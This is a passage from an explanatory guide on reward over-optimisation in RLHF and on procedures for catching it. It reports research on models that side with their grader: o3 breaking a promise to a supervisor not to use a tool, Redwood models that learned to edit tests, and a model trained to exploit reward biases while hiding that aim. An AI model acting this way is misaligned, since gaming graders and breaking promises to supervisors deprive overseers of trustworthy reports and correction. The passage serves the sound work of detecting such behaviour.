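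Developers can also limit the reward itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method by Moskovitz and colleagues. Developers first deliberately overtrain one policy to find the reward score at which true quality starts to fall. They then train a new policy only until it reaches that score, while keeping it as close as possible to its starting point. This requires an extra training run and a trustworthy measure of quality.

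A constraint helps most when it doesn't share the reward model's errors. For example, a language-identification program can detect when a translation policy copies its source text, even if the quality metric scores the copy highly. But constraints stop only the faults that somebody has thought to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

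### A checking procedure

Before training starts, the developer should set aside some raters and at least one metric for testing only. The metric should not come from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data as the original, and with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking, and its win rates for the policy fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

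During training, the developer saves versions of the policy at several KL distances and has the held-out raters compare each one with the starting policy. The raters' preferences can then go on the same graph as the reward model's predictions. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| KL divergence, nats | Predicted win rate | Raters' win rate | Raters' win rate at equal length |
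| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| 16 | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| 36 | 83% | 68% | 60% |
| 64 | 91% | 59% | 50% |

The third version has the highest raw win rate, but the second is better after a length correction like the one Stiennon's group applied to summaries. With 1,000 comparisons per version, each raw win rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the third version's raw lead over the second could be due to chance. The developer should keep the second version.

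The developer should also read the highest-scoring outputs, since the reward model's errors are concentrated there. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. Anyone reading a page of its highest-scoring answers would notice this pattern. Once a reader notices such a pattern, a program can count how often it occurs in the outputs and in the training data, as Eisenstein's group did with lists.

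Finally, developers should include some outputs they already know to be right or wrong among those that raters judge. Wen and colleagues used questions that several people had answered without a time limit, and programs they could check with an average of 34 tests per problem. If raters approve more wrong answers after training than before, the policy has become more persuasive. An automatic detector may not be a substitute. Wen and colleagues tried one that almost perfectly detected a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own model's misleading outputs.

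These checks help identify the cause. If the reward model often disagrees with raters about ordinary outputs, it probably needs more data. If it disagrees with them only about the policy's latest outputs, it needs fresh comparisons. If it agrees with raters about both, but the raters are wrong where the truth is known, the raters need more time, better evidence or a different question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also recommends testing with prompts designed to cause failures and checking calibration, for example whether outputs with a predicted win rate of 90% win that often.

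### Models that side with their grader

Checks like these can miss a problem if a model behaves well only because it has learned what its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3. The model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

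The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency by changing what models had learned about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure was

rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

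A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would score −100. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might reasonably treat it as the users' taste too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

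They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could not finish its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
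| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when the grader rewarded finishing. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on learning that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was fairly trustworthy.

Training that rewards cheating makes models more likely to choose what the grader prefers. Redwood Research, a safety research group, trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On a choice between two ways of writing a list in Python, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and rose from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

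The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, some of which showed no clear increase. The fine-tuning might also have changed the models in unintended ways. But if the pattern is common, more feedback may not solve it, because correcting a model's behaviour in one setting may only teach it what the grader rewards there.

Developers can test whether their checks would catch a model that hides what it is doing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit reward models' biases while concealing that aim, so that other researchers can practise detecting it.
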